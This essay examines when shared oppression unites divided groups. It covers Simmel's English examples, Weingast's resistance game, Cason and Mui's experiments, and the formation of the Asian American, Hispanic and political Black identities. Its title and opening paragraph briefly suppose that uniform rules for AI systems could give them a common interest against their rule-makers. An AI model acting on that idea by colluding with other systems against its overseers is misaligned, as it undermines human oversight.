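# Shared oppression as a force that unites divided groups, and what it implies for blanket policies toward AI

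## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

People divided by religion, rank or origin sometimes unite when one power mistreats them all. The claim that shared mistreatment causes them to unite is old, and sociologists, political scientists and economists each have a version of it. If it also applies to artificial intelligence systems, rules that treat every system alike could give those systems a common interest against the people who wrote the rules.

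English history supplies one example for the claim and one against it. Both come from *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, an English collection of the German sociologist's writings. For centuries after Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 that bound the king to respect certain rights, the clergy and the common people sided with the nobility whenever the limits on the crown were in danger. Later English laws restricted Presbyterians, Catholics and Jews in voting, property, military service and government posts, but these groups did not unite. Presbyterians and Catholics hated each other even more than the established church hated either.

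### Simmel and Coser

The idea is much older than sociology. The Roman historian Sallust, writing in the first century BC, blamed Rome's internal strife on its destruction of Carthage, because fear of Carthage had kept the citizens together. Tierney's *Does America need an enemy?* retells the argument for modern American politics. Simmel extended it from foreign enemies to rulers. He thought a shared enemy binds people strongly, and more strongly when that enemy also rules them.

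In *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology* (1896), Simmel argued that subjects of one ruler become conscious of belonging together because their interests meet at a single point, and that opposing a unified power forces them to unify too. He also expected the reverse, that when the monarch falls or gradually loses power, the political unity often disappears and party factions multiply.

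Conflict also prevents people from ignoring one another. Simmel observed in *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904) that people who dislike each other can live side by side in peacetime because each goes his own way. A fight forces them together, and they either tolerate each other completely or break apart. He gives the example of a family with strong but hidden differences. A moment of danger either secures its unity for a long time or destroys it for good.

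Simmel argued that common oppression overrides groups' hostility toward each other, at least outwardly, only when that hostility is below a certain level. Otherwise it makes relations worse, partly because any new irritation adds to the resentment that already dominates, and partly because suffering close together shows people how far apart they are. Simmel used this to explain why the English dissenters stayed divided.

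The explanation is plausible, but he offers no way to measure the hostility before the pressure begins. We can only infer afterward that it was below the threshold if the group united, or above it if the group split. Until somebody measures prior hostility separately from the outcome, the theory fits any outcome.

Simmel also argued that making subjects equal can weaken their resistance to a despot, which is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the claim. He wrote that despots like to level their subjects because strong intermediate ranks compete with the despot's own position. On his account, a society of similar people arranged in ranks resists despotism strongly, while one of very different people in unorganised equality resists it only slightly. The second society is close to the situation the claim describes, in which unlike groups bear one equal burden.

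Simmel also had evidence pointing the other way. William the Conqueror kept Anglo-Saxon law for the Anglo-Saxons while his Normans brought their own, and he used the differences between the two codes to enlarge his power. Absolutism then declined as the two peoples merged. In the 1904 essay, Simmel describes dissenting sects that rejected approaches from the government because any partial concession would have tempted their less resolute members to compromise. These cases suggest that treating subjects differently helps a ruler keep them apart, but they do not establish that removing the differences brings them together.

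The American sociologist Lewis Coser, in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), turned this material into propositions about when conflict unites a society and when it divides one. He wrote that conflict with some people produces coalitions with others, including people previously unrelated or hostile, but that quarrels inside a group do great harm unless the parties still share its basic values. Together with Simmel's threshold, this suggests that the claim requires members of the oppressed class to have some bond that predates the oppression and to see the threat as one to the whole class. A Presbyterian who approved of the laws against Catholics, and objected only to their being applied to him, would meet neither condition.

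Coser also argued that people in a flexible society belong to many groups and have many small quarrels that cut across one another, so opponents in one quarrel can be allies in another. In a rigid society, hostility has no outlet, so it builds up, and when it breaks out it divides people along one major line. On this view, mistreating a whole class is dangerous partly because of the mistreatment itself and partly because individual members have no way to settle their particular complaints.

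### What "treated alike" means

The phrase "treated alike" covers at least two different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from running them together.

Uniform treatment means that a power applies the same burden to every member of a class, whatever their subgroup. Graded treatment means that it gives some subgroups better terms than others. Neither definition covers whether obedience is rewarded. That requires a separate term, treatment regardless of conduct, which means a burden that falls equally on those who obey and those who resist.

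Suppose an army occupies a town where two peoples live and imposes a curfew on both. Patrols jail anyone they catch outside and leave everyone else alone. The treatment is uniform because both peoples face the same rules, but residents can stay safe by staying indoors. Now suppose that after each attack on a patrol, the army burns ten houses chosen by lot from the whole town. The treatment is still uniform, but staying indoors no longer protects anyone. If the army instead chose all ten houses from one people's streets, members of that people would be at risk regardless of their conduct, but treatment across the town would be graded, because one people would be treated worse than the other.

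The curfew gives both peoples the same thing to resent, but it also gives each resident a good reason to do nothing about it. The burnings take away much of that reason. They also create common fate, in which people expect that what happens to one member will happen to all. (Strictly, the lottery burns ten houses and spares the rest, so the residents share only the exposure.) The residents may or may not then develop solidarity, which here means willingness to make sacrifices for other members of the class, beyond merely sharing their complaint. For example, a family shows solidarity by hiding a fugitive who belongs to the other people, but not yet by cursing the patrols that both peoples face.

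By these definitions, Simmel's two English examples look less alike. The laws against dissenters were roughly uniform across the sects, but a dissenter could escape them by conforming to the state church, so the laws did not apply regardless of conduct. The medieval coalition against the crown was hardly a case of equal mistreatment, because nobles, burghers and peasants lived on very unequal terms. By Simmel's account, they united because only a law applying to all of them could limit the king, so the nobles could keep their freedoms only if the weaker classes kept theirs. This interdependence can exist with or without equal treatment.

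### Why a common interest may produce no action

Even people who agree completely about their oppressor may do nothing because of the collective action problem. Everyone would gain if enough people acted, but each person does better by letting others take the risk.

In a hypothetical village, 100 households each owe a tax of 10 coins. If at least 60 refuse to pay, the collector gives up and the tax ends for everybody, but each refusing household still spends 5 coins' worth of time and trouble. If fewer than 60 refuse, the collector still collects the tax from everyone and fines each refuser 50 coins.

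Consider one household deciding what to do:

| How many others refuse | If this household refuses | If it pays when asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 58 or fewer | loses 60 | loses 10 |
| exactly 59 | loses 5 | loses 10 |
| 60 or more | loses 5 | loses nothing |

The household does better by refusing only in the middle row, where its choice decides the outcome. In every other case it does better by staying out, and the same is true for each of its neighbours. Quite possibly no household will refuse, even though all hundred would be better off if 60 did.

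The tax in this village is perfectly uniform, but that doesn't solve the problem. Every household would benefit if the refusal succeeded, which also tempts each one to let others do the work. Changing the numbers in the table could help, whether through a smaller loss from refusing, a harsher penalty for obeying, or a reason for each household to think its own choice will decide the outcome.

Economists have studied this as the common-enemy effect. *Common‐Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) defines it as an increase in cooperation caused by interaction with a common enemy, which may be a person, a group or nature. One strand of the theory it reviews concerns the middle row, since a threat can make each player's effort more critical to the result. Other strands treat the effect as a coalition against one player in a contest, or formalize the proverb that the enemy of my enemy is my friend.

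The details of the threat matter a great deal in these models. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, compared an intelligent attacker with a natural hazard such as a flood. The attacker's intelligence makes a difference only if the defenders set their defences first and visibly, which exposes anyone who fails to defend, and if the attacker cannot commit to striking at random. Even then, whether joint defence becomes more likely depends on the parameters of the game. A game with two groups and a ruler who can choose whom to burden shows the difference between uniform and graded treatment more directly.

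### Complaint, identity and joint action

Writers who say that oppression "united" people may mean that they shared a complaint, that they came to think of themselves as one group, or that they made sacrifices to act together. Any of these can occur without the others.

Simmel's mildest case is a railway carriage in which a few well-mannered strangers sit among vulgar company. The strangers feel that they are on the same side, though they exchange no words or looks. The feeling ends when they leave the train. Wage-earners in his day had a more durable sense that all workers belonged together because they all faced the employers. He thought this general sense could not become practical as a whole, although at certain points it led to parties and wage struggles. One might call it an identity that mostly failed to produce joint action.

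A coalition can also form without a shared identity. In eighteenth-century Britain the most extreme Whigs, under William Pulteney, joined the high Tories to bring down the Whig minister Robert Walpole. The two factions had no common identity and barely a common complaint, since the Whigs thought Walpole was not Whig enough and the Tories opposed Whigs on principle. Simmel concluded that even bitter enmity does not prevent a coalition against a common enemy. Such coalitions may also be short-lived. The Greek cities that fought Persia together separated again once the danger had passed, whereas the Swiss and the Dutch, who united against Austria and Spain, stayed united and found other uses for their union.

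A revolt is therefore weak evidence that the groups share an identity, and grumbling is weak evidence that they will revolt. Of the three outcomes, joint action that requires sacrifice is the hardest to produce and the one a ruler has most reason to fear.

### Why famous revolts are weak evidence

Cases in which oppression united divided groups are easier to find than cases in which the same oppression did not. Uprisings that brought such groups together are recorded in trials, official reports and songs, and commemorated by national holidays, while a province where two oppressed peoples went on distrusting each other for eighty years leaves only routine records such as tax rolls. A collection of examples of unity is therefore subject to selection bias, because the outcome determines which cases are easy to find.

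The bias can reverse a conclusion. Imagine 500 provinces under uniform treatment, 10 of which have a joint revolt, and 100 under graded treatment, 4 of which do. Joint revolt is twice as common under graded treatment, at 4 percent compared with 2 percent. But in a chronicle of only the 14 revolts, 10 of them, about 71 percent, would be under uniform treatment, and a reader could easily conclude that treating people alike makes them rebel together. Finding the actual rates requires also counting the 586 provinces without a joint revolt.

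Research on a related claim, that external conflict increases internal cohesion, gives some reason to take the problem seriously. Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed work from four disciplines and found that the claim was easy to illustrate but not uniformly true, and that a number of other variables intervened. Sociologists later lost interest in the link, according to *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011).

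Recent studies of American politics give the claim even less support. Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, used opinion polls and a survey experiment about a security threat from China, and found that foreign threats have limited power to explain polarization in the United States. In the pre-registered experiments in *Us And Them* (2025), vivid foreign threats did not by themselves reduce domestic polarization. *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?* reports no measurable change in affective polarization, or how much partisans dislike the other side. However, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) points to many studies since Muzafer Sherif's classic work in which hostile groups warmed to each other when they faced a common enemy.

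None of these studies directly tests whether shared oppression unites divided groups. A foreign rival does not tax Americans or decide where they may live, and Simmel expected a stronger effect when the enemy is also the ruler. But the claim that a foreign rival unites a country also once seemed obvious, and it seemed much less so after researchers began making comparisons.

A fair test of the claim would compare groups under a uniform burden with groups under a graded one, in conditions otherwise as similar as possible. Researchers should choose cases by how the ruling power treated people, before looking at whether they revolted. Observations from before and after a change in policy help a great deal, because if two groups already cooperated before the ruler began to treat them alike, the equal treatment can't have caused their cooperation. Researchers should also record beforehand how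 hostile the groups were to each other, so that the evidence could disprove Simmel's threshold, and specify in advance whether they are measuring complaint, identity or joint action.

Even then, the direction of cause is hard to establish, because rulers watch for coalitions and respond to them. A Moravian ordinance of 1628, which Simmel quotes, reserved all federations and coalitions, for whatever purpose, to the king. Where such a ban works, subjects may feel strong solidarity without visibly acting together. A ruler who has just put down a joint revolt may also begin to punish everyone alike because they united. Uniform treatment and unity will then appear together in the records, but the unity will have caused the treatment.

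## How equal treatment changes the incentives to resist together

Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that officials respect citizens' rights only when it is in their interest. That depends on whether citizens will act together against a violation, which is difficult when the violation hurts only some of them.

His game has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler moves first and can leave both groups alone, take from both, or take from one and share the proceeds with the other. Both groups see the ruler's choice, and each then decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to resist. Resistance works only if both groups resist, and a group that resists loses something whether or not it works.

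Suppose each group starts with 10, a group loses 1 by resisting, and successful resistance restores what the ruler took. The table compares a ruler who takes 3 from each group with one who takes 3 from group A and gives 1 of those 3 to group B.

| Who resists | Ruler takes 3 from each | Ruler takes 3 from A, gives 1 to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | A has 9, B has 9 | A has 9, B has 9 |
| Only A | A has 6, B has 7 | A has 6, B has 11 |
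| Only B | A has 7, B has 6 | A has 7, B has 10 |
| Neither | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 7, B has 11 |

Under equal treatment, joint resistance is stable because a group that drops out while the other resists sees its payoff fall from 9 to 7. Joint submission is also stable because a group that resists alone sees its payoff fall from 7 to 6. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither group gains by changing only its own choice. When the ruler pays B, B does better by standing aside whatever A does, so joint resistance is no longer stable. A can work this out, so A submits.

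So equal treatment makes unity possible but not certain. How likely it is depends on how much each group trusts the other to resist. If A thinks B will resist with probability p, resisting gives A an average of 6 + 3p and submitting gives it 7, so A should resist only if p is above one third. In general, p must be higher than the cost of resisting divided by the amount the ruler takes. If he took 6 from each group, any chance above one in six would be enough.

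The burdens do not have to be equal for both groups to prefer joint resistance. If the ruler takes 3 from A and 2 from B, B still prefers joint resistance, which leaves it with 9, to submission, which leaves it with 8. But B needs more confidence that A will resist, a probability above one half. If the ruler takes only 0.5 from B, B keeps 9.5 by submitting and would have 9 after a successful revolt, so it stays out. The ruler can therefore keep B out by taking less from it, without giving it anything. In this game, a group gains from successful joint resistance only if it loses more to the ruler than it would spend on resisting him. Equal treatment guarantees that if this is true of one group it is true of the other, provided that both would spend the same amount on resistance. This also fits Simmel's medieval coalition, whose members lived on very unequal terms but all had something to lose.

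Weingast applied the framework to the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Whigs had tried to keep James II from inheriting the English throne, and the Tories had defended his right to it. He lost the throne after alienating the Tories as well.

### What the ruler gains by dividing

In the worked example, the ruler collects 6 if he takes from both groups and they submit. If he divides them, he gets only 2, which is 4 less, but he can count on keeping it. If joint resistance would leave him with nothing, he does better on average by taking from both unless he thinks the chance of a joint revolt is above two thirds. A ruler who would also lose his throne or his life should switch to dividing them when the chance is still well below that.

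This also explains why he never leaves both groups alone in a single play of the game. Leaving them alone gains him nothing, while dividing them gains him 2 at no risk, because B can't credibly promise to help A.

Repetition can change B's calculation. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, describe Weingast's solution, in which each group resists every breach as long as the other has always done so. If either group ever submits to a breach, cooperation ends, and from then on the ruler takes from both groups and both submit.

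In the example, if B helps A, it gets 9 coins this round and 10 in every later round, because the ruler stops. If B stands aside, it gets 11 this round and 7 in every later round. Helping therefore costs B 2 coins now and saves it 3 in each later round, which is worthwhile if B values a coin next round at more than two fifths of a coin today. In this solution, a favoured group has a reason to resist because it expects the ruler to treat it like the other group later.

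Cason and Mui pointed out that the ruler can use repetition too. If B helps A this round, the ruler can take from B in the next and pay A. B then loses its favoured position and keeps suffering unless A helps it in turn. Even a B that dislikes the ruler enough to resist when doing so leaves it worse off may hesitate if it doubts that A would do the same. The repeated game also has an equilibrium in which the ruler exploits the same group forever, so patience alone doesn't guarantee that the groups will resist together.

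### What decides between resisting and submitting

Two equally burdened groups each want to resist if the other will. Which of the two stable outcomes they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, since the payoffs alone don't determine it.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied the same problem for crowds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be acting before that person will join. If ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first acts alone, which brings in the second, and so on until all ten are acting. If the ruler exempts the person with threshold 2 from the burden, that person stays at home. The first two people still act, but nobody else is willing to join a crowd of two, so the revolt ends there even though nine of the ten still face the burden.

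The same ten people show why a division between groups matters even when the ruler treats everyone alike. Suppose the five with the lowest thresholds belong to group A and the other five to group B. If people count everyone in the street, all ten act. If they count only their own group, all five members of A act but no member of B does, because even the member of B with the lowest threshold needs five others to act first and counts none. To bring B into the protest, equal treatment would have to make its members count protesters from A, and the model doesn't explain how that would happen.

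In practice nobody can observe these thresholds. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991), a paper on the East European revolutions of 1989, that people under a repressive government hide their real opinion of it. A society can therefore be close to revolt without the ruler or his opponents knowing. This means a long quiet period under equal treatment is poor evidence that people are content, and a sudden revolt need not mean that their treatment has changed.

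Expectations also depend on what people know about each other's knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains public ceremonies partly by the common knowledge they create, since people in a crowd learn the ceremony's message and see that others have learned it too.

A public rule that applies to everyone can work in the same way. Suppose the ruler's collectors visit each household privately at night. A knows what it paid but not whether B paid. If A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B has an exemption, it puts the chance that B will resist at no more than 30 percent. That is below the one third A needs, so A submits, even if B paid in full and was ready to fight. If a crier instead announces one tax for all to both groups in the market square, each group learns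 that the other faces the tax and that the other knows the same about it. A then has one less reason to doubt that B will resist, though it may still have others. The announcement also has this effect only if people believe it. If a ruler is known for making secret exceptions, each group may suspect that the other has one, which gives the ruler some of the benefit of division even when there are no exceptions.

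### Threats that divide people who are treated alike

Rulers can also wait to divide groups until one of them tries to resist. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) modelled kleptocrats, rulers such as Mobutu in the Congo who expropriate their citizens' wealth for their own use. In their model, citizens can depose the ruler only by cooperating. If one group proposes this, he imposes a punitive tax on it and uses the proceeds to buy off the group whose agreement it needs.

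In the example, suppose the ruler takes 3 from each group and A proposes a revolt. He responds by taking 6 from A and nothing from B. B now has 10, more than the 9 it would have after a successful revolt, so it declines to join, and A is left with 4. A foresees this and never proposes the revolt, so both groups keep paying 3 and the ruler never has to carry out his threat.

This makes the historical record harder to interpret. When the prospect of unequal treatment keeps two equally burdened groups apart, an observer might mistake the case for evidence against the claim that equal treatment unites people. A proper test has to account for what the ruler could offer and to whom, as well as what he was doing at the time.

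Rulers have other ways to divide people, and some require no money. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) argues that the phrase covers related ideas with different mechanisms, and uses two games to sort them. In the stag hunt, cooperation is best for everyone but risky for anyone who tries it alone. The two equally taxed groups are in this position, and a believable rumour that B has made a private deal may be enough to keep A at home. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma, each side gains immediately by letting the other down, and only the prospect of future rounds keeps them cooperating. A rumour can do damage there too, but a ruler can also raise the immediate reward for betrayal or convince one side that the relationship will soon end.

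### The game in the laboratory

In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, Cason and Mui tested Weingast's game on 522 students at Purdue and Monash universities. They had already reported the results for 144 of these students in Cason and Mui (2007). The students played for money in groups of three, one as leader and two as responders, and kept those roles for about 50 rounds. The instructions used neutral words and did not mention rulers or victims.

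If the leader left both responders alone, he earned 6 and they earned 8 each. If he took from both and they did not stop him, he earned 12 and they earned 2 each. If he took from one and favoured the other, he earned 8, the victim earned 2 and the favoured responder earned 9. If both responders resisted, the leader earned nothing and they earned 7 each.

When leaders took equally from both responders in the first ten rounds, joint resistance defeated them 69 percent of the time. At that rate, taking from both earns a leader about 3.7 on average, less than the 6 he gets by leaving them alone. The leaders seem to have learned this quickly, since after the tenth round 95.5 percent of their transgressions targeted only one responder.

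Division was much harder to resist, as the averages from the later rounds show:

| Who played together | Joint resistance to division, without and with messages | Leader transgressed, without and with messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New partners every round | 7.1%, 14.8% | 92.5%, 75.3% |
| Same partners for 8 rounds | 8.4%, 16.0% | 79.8%, 60.1% |
| Same partners, random end after 8 rounds on average | 9.5%, 26.9% | 87.9%, 53.2% |
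| Same partners for 50 rounds | 14.0%, 22.4% | 67.4%, 44.3% |

The gap between 69 percent and roughly 10 percent is about the most direct evidence available that equal treatment makes joint resistance easier, but I would not read it as an exact measure of the effect. The leaders chose whom to take from, the 69 percent comes from early rounds when people were still learning, and the table leaves out the first 20 rounds. The averages also combine very different sessions. In the 50-round games with messages, joint resistance occurred 88.9 percent of the time in one session and never in another.

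Messages helped responders resist together in every version. After seeing the leader's choice, each responder could privately tell the other whether they intended to resist, without being bound by it. The two jointly resisted in 48 to 70 percent of cases when both signalled resistance, but in less than 4 percent when the favoured responder did not signal it. The victim's message mattered less, presumably because everyone already knows the victim has a grievance.

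The leaders also retaliated, as Cason and Mui had expected. Among the eight-round games in which the leader kept transgressing to the end or nearly so, there were nine in which only the favoured responder resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader made that responder the next victim. To test whether fear of retaliation was discouraging resistance, the experimenters shuffled the responders' labels each round so that the leader could not tell who had resisted. Resistance by favoured responders rose from 12.8 to 30.2 percent, and joint resistance from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

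Hiding people's identities had this large effect without changing anyone's payoffs, which suggests that a ruler needs to know who broke ranks to keep groups divided. Cason and Mui connected this to a Chinese rule requiring microblog users to register under their real names.

Favoured responders sometimes resisted even in games with new partners every round, where helping could not benefit them later. Weingast's payoffs give them no reason to do this. Some people apparently accept a loss to stop a leader they disapprove of, so a ruler who counts on pure self-interest will occasionally meet unexpected resistance. However, the participants were strangers with no history of hatred, so these games could not show whether a Presbyterian would do the same for a Catholic.

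### Groups are not single players

In Weingast's game, each group is a single player, so a group that decides to resist does so. Real groups consist of people who each face the collective action problem, and the game starts after they have solved it. The laboratory version also leaves out this problem, because each group was one student.

The omission is serious because joint resistance can be stable between A and B even when most people inside each group would rather leave it to their neighbours, like the households in the village tax example. Punishing people regardless of conduct reduces this free-riding, but taxing A and B equally does not.

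The game better describes groups that already have some organisation, such as a church, guild or union that can reward members who turn out and shame those who don't. This also gives rulers a reason to fear associations with no political purpose. Cason and Mui argued that ongoing social contact of any kind helps people find out who would stand by them.

But a ruler can bribe the leaders of an organised group. If A acts only when its elders tell it to, he can tax A and B at the same rate and quietly exempt the elders of both. The two groups are still treated equally, but the people who could have coordinated a revolt have the least reason to start one.

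## How a category imposed from outside becomes a shared identity

In Granovetter's model of crowds, a protest that begins in group A spreads to group B only if enough members of B count A's protesters when deciding whether enough people have joined. They are more likely to do so if they share a pan-ethnic identity with A, one that covers several peoples who once saw themselves as distinct. "Asian American" is one of the best-documented examples. It covers immigrants from countries with different languages and religions, some of which had fought each other.

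In outline, the process has four steps. First, officials, employers or attackers begin treating several peoples as one. Second, law and work put those peoples in a similar position. Third, some of their members form organisations under a common name. Fourth, ordinary people eventually use the name for themselves. The process can stall at any step, and often does at the last.

### From separate peoples to Asian Americans

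American law placed Asian immigrants in a common position long before they shared a name. Congress barred Chinese labourers in 1882, and in two cases in the 1920s the Supreme Court ruled that Asians were not "free White persons" and so could not be naturalised. Ruiz, Noe-Bustamante and Shah (2023), in *Diverse Cultures and Shared Experiences Shape Asian American Identities*, trace the later identity to this history of exclusion. Yet the groups organised separately for about another forty years, and the sociologist Dina Okamoto said in a lecture reported by the student newspaper Daily Nexus that they did not form alliances before 1968.

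The delay is less surprising because Congress excluded immigrants one group at a time, barring most Indians in 1917, most Japanese in 1924 and nearly all Filipinos in 1934. Any group that could still enter had a reason to keep its distance from those already barred.

Exclusion also divided the Chinese among themselves. Kim (2020) notes in *Racism Is Not Enough* that the 1882 act exempted merchants. Merchants led the Chinese Benevolent Association, which supported the poor, settled disputes and controlled the trades that employed most Chinese labourers. They had the means to organise a protest, but they also had their exemption to lose. Instead, they made money by turning Chinatown into a tourist attraction.

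In *Asian American Panethnicity*, an essay that updates her 1992 book, Espiritu observes that most Asians in the United States before the Second World War were immigrants with no common language. By 1960 about two thirds of those in California were American-born and could talk to each other in English. Housing barriers were also falling, so more of them lived in mixed neighbourhoods. College students then took up a common Asian cause, modelling it on the Black and Chicano movements and the anticolonial revolutions in Asia.

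One of these activists, Yuji Ichioka, coined the term "Asian American" and founded the Asian American Political Alliance at Berkeley in 1968. Within two years at least forty grassroots organisations and four newspapers were using the name, according to SPARC's history of the movement, *1960s Yellow Power*. The organisations were less mixed than the name implied. In the student strike at San Francisco State in 1968 and 1969, the "Asian contingent" combined a Chinese group, a Filipino group and a mostly Japanese branch of Ichioka's alliance.

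Government money gave people a more practical reason to use the category. Espiritu notes that welfare agencies often treated all Asians as one group when distributing resources, so groups that depended on public support had to deal with the agencies as Asians. This uniform treatment encouraged joint organisation even though it was partly a benefit.

People could join the new organisations and keep their older identities. When the Census Bureau proposed merging its separate Asian codes into one for the 1980 and 1990 censuses, a pan-Asian coalition that included Chinese, Japanese and Filipino Americans successfully lobbied it to keep counting each group separately.

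### Mistaken for Japanese, in 1941 and in 1982

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. It did not intern Chinese Americans, whose country of origin was an ally. Some Chinese Americans wore badges or put up shop signs saying they were Chinese, so that nobody would mistake them for Japanese. In her 1992 book, Espiritu called this disidentification, which means distancing one's group from another to avoid being blamed for its supposed misdeeds. Congress repealed Chinese exclusion in 1943, while Japanese Americans were still in the camps.

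Selective treatment thus coincided with distancing, as we would expect from Weingast's game when the ruler spares a group. The case isn't a clean test, though, because Japan had been waging a full-scale war in China since 1937, and many Chinese Americans might have refused to stand with Japanese Americans even if the government had interned both.

In 1982 two white men in the Detroit area beat a Chinese American named Vincent Chin to death, allegedly because they thought he was Japanese. Detroit's car industry was laying off workers, and many people blamed Japanese competition. A judge sentenced the killers to three years' probation and a fine. Aoki (2013) describes how Asian Americans began to organise after the sentence, learned that the Michigan branch of the American Civil Liberties Union had no interest in the case, and built a pan-Asian coalition anyway. Espiritu writes that for some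 who joined, it was their first pan-Asian effort. She also finds that anti-Asian violence has consistently drawn more pan-Asian support than any other issue.

A badge identifying the wearer as Chinese was of some use in 1941 because the government itself distinguished between Chinese and Japanese. Chin's killers apparently did not, and many Asian Americans concluded that any of them could be the next victim. This common fate did not depend on conduct, since nothing Chin could have done as a law-abiding Chinese American would have made him look less Japanese to his attackers. But activists had spent fourteen years building pan-Asian organisations before he died. The same killing in 1950, before those organisations existed, might well have led only Chinese Americans to protest.

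### Where people worked and lived

A famous example like the Chin case tells us little about how often shared treatment fails to unite people. In *Toward a Theory of Panethnicity*, Okamoto (2003) studied the question more systematically, assembling a data set of collective action events involving Asian Americans over time to compare two explanations. The first is that Asian groups act together because they compete with other ethnic or racial groups. The second is that they do so because working in the same occupations gives them common interests and brings them into contact.

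Her study depends on distinguishing job segregation between Asians and whites from job segregation among Asian groups. A hypothetical town with Chinese workers, Japanese workers and a white majority shows the difference. If the Chinese and Japanese all work together in canneries that employ no whites, they are fully segregated from whites but not from each other. If the Chinese all work in laundries and the Japanese all work as gardeners, they are just as segregated from whites, but Chinese and Japanese workers never meet on the job and have no employer in common.

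Okamoto found that segregation of Asians as a group made pan-Asian action more frequent, while segregation and competition among Asian subgroups made it less frequent. Her earlier dissertation, *Towards a theory of panethnicity* (2001), used census data, government documents, a directory of associations and national newspapers. It also covered intermarriage and the founding of organisations, and its findings again favoured occupational segregation over competition as an explanation.

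This is good evidence for a narrower version of the claim. Shared low status seems to produce more joint action when it also brings people together. These results suggest that a power that confined every group to bad jobs would face less joint action if it gave each group a different job.

The evidence still comes from one country over a few decades when much else was changing. In 1970 Japanese, Chinese and Filipino Americans made up about 95 percent of the Asian American population, according to figures Espiritu cites. The 2000 census recorded 24 national-origin groups, none with more than a quarter of the total. Newspapers are also more likely to report large protests than small ones, so event counts based on their coverage tend to miss small protests.

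Okamoto also found that organising along ethnic lines generally made pan-Asian action easier, even though a strong Chinese association might be expected to compete with a pan-Asian one for members and attention. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Dina Okamoto on the Construction of Panethnicity*, her 2014 book *Redefining Race* describes how separate organisations first built solidarity within each community, and some of their leaders then took up policies that also helped other groups.

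Kim's comparison of three cities tests the role of shared status more directly. In the 1960s and 1970s, redevelopment threatened the Chinatowns of San Francisco, Seattle and Vancouver. All three cities had a long history of anti-Asian racism, and whites in all three had treated the Chinese and other Asians as "Orientals". Chinese activists in each city looked for allies, with different results:

| City | Allies of the Chinese in the housing campaign |
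| --- | --- |
| San Francisco | Filipinos, but not Japanese |
| Seattle | Filipinos and Japanese |
| Vancouver | Southern and eastern Europeans |

Kim argues that activists wanted many allies, because officials and politicians pay more attention to large coalitions, but also wanted allies who were easy to work with. Neighbours whose children had gone to the same schools were easier to work with than strangers. Immigration law had determined which peoples were in each city, and segregation had determined who lived near whom. In Vancouver, the most suitable allies happened to be European.

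Two factors can explain three outcomes fairly easily, so Kim's theory needs to be tested in more cities. Vancouver is still valuable as a documented case in which shared racial status did not produce a race-based coalition.

### Categories with other makers

Oppression was only one of the causes of the "Hispanic" category. Kim notes that before the 1960s, a coalition of Mexicans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans in the United States was unrealistic. The sociologist G. Cristina Mora argued in *Making Hispanics* (2014) that activists, government officials and Spanish-language broadcasters made the category together because each had a use for it. Activists wanted a national constituency large enough to win federal attention and grants. Census officials were under pressure to count Latin American minorities better. Broadcasters wanted to offer advertisers a single national audience and could use census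 figures to show its size. The three groups also left the definition vague so that each could adapt it.

Discrimination helps explain what the activists wanted, but it explains little of what the broadcasters did. According to Mora, many people would have heard much less about being Hispanic without the broadcasters.

The number of people whom the census counted as American Indian rose from about 520,000 in 1960 to almost 1.9 million in 1990. Births cannot account for that increase, so many people must have changed how they reported their race. Joane Nagel, in *American Indian Ethnic Renewal* (1996), attributed the change to federal policy, the ethnic politics of the civil rights era and Indian activism such as the occupation of Alcatraz from 1969 to 1971. Some of the federal policies, such as boarding schools and relocation to cities, were meant to dissolve Indian identity, but they mixed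 people from different tribes and taught them English, which made it easier for them to organise as Indians. However, the largest increases came after 1970, when federal policy was becoming less hostile and there was more to gain from identifying as Indian, which suggests that oppression alone did not create the identity.

### "Black" in South Africa and Britain

Under apartheid, South African law gave Africans, Indians and people it called Coloured different rights, with Africans the worst off. This unequal treatment gave the groups reason to stay apart, but the South African Students' Organisation, whose best-known leader was Steve Biko, called all of them Black, a political use of the word comparable to that in Haiti's 1805 constitution. The students' 1971 manifesto defined Black people as those who suffered discrimination as a group by law or tradition and who also identified themselves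 as a unit in the struggle against it. Biko considered a man who worked for the apartheid police "non-white" rather than Black.

With this definition, the students replaced an official category with one they had chosen. The definition also excluded oppressed people who felt no solidarity, so solidarity among those it counted as Black is poor evidence that oppression creates it.

Activists in Britain used "black" in a similar way in the 1970s and 1980s, applying it to people of African, Caribbean and South Asian descent on the grounds that they all faced the same racism. This usage, known as political Blackness, survives in the names of groups such as Southall Black Sisters, founded in 1979. It became less common from the late 1980s. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that fought discrimination, stopped recommending that Asians be classed as black, and the 1991 census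 listed Indians, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis separately.

The sociologist Tariq Modood was the best-known critic of political Blackness, notably in *Political Blackness and British Asians* (1994). He argued that most British Asians did not think of themselves as black, and that because the word usually meant people of African descent, it gave Asians a secondary place in their own movement. He also argued that the term reduced racism to colour and so hid the hostility that many Asians faced because of their culture or religion. Defenders of the term could reply that it was only meant to express common opposition to racism. But Modood thought that people find the strength to resist in what they value about themselves, and that a name taken from their oppression leaves most of that out. The protests against Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses* in 1989, in which British Muslims mobilised as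 Muslims, gave his argument some support.

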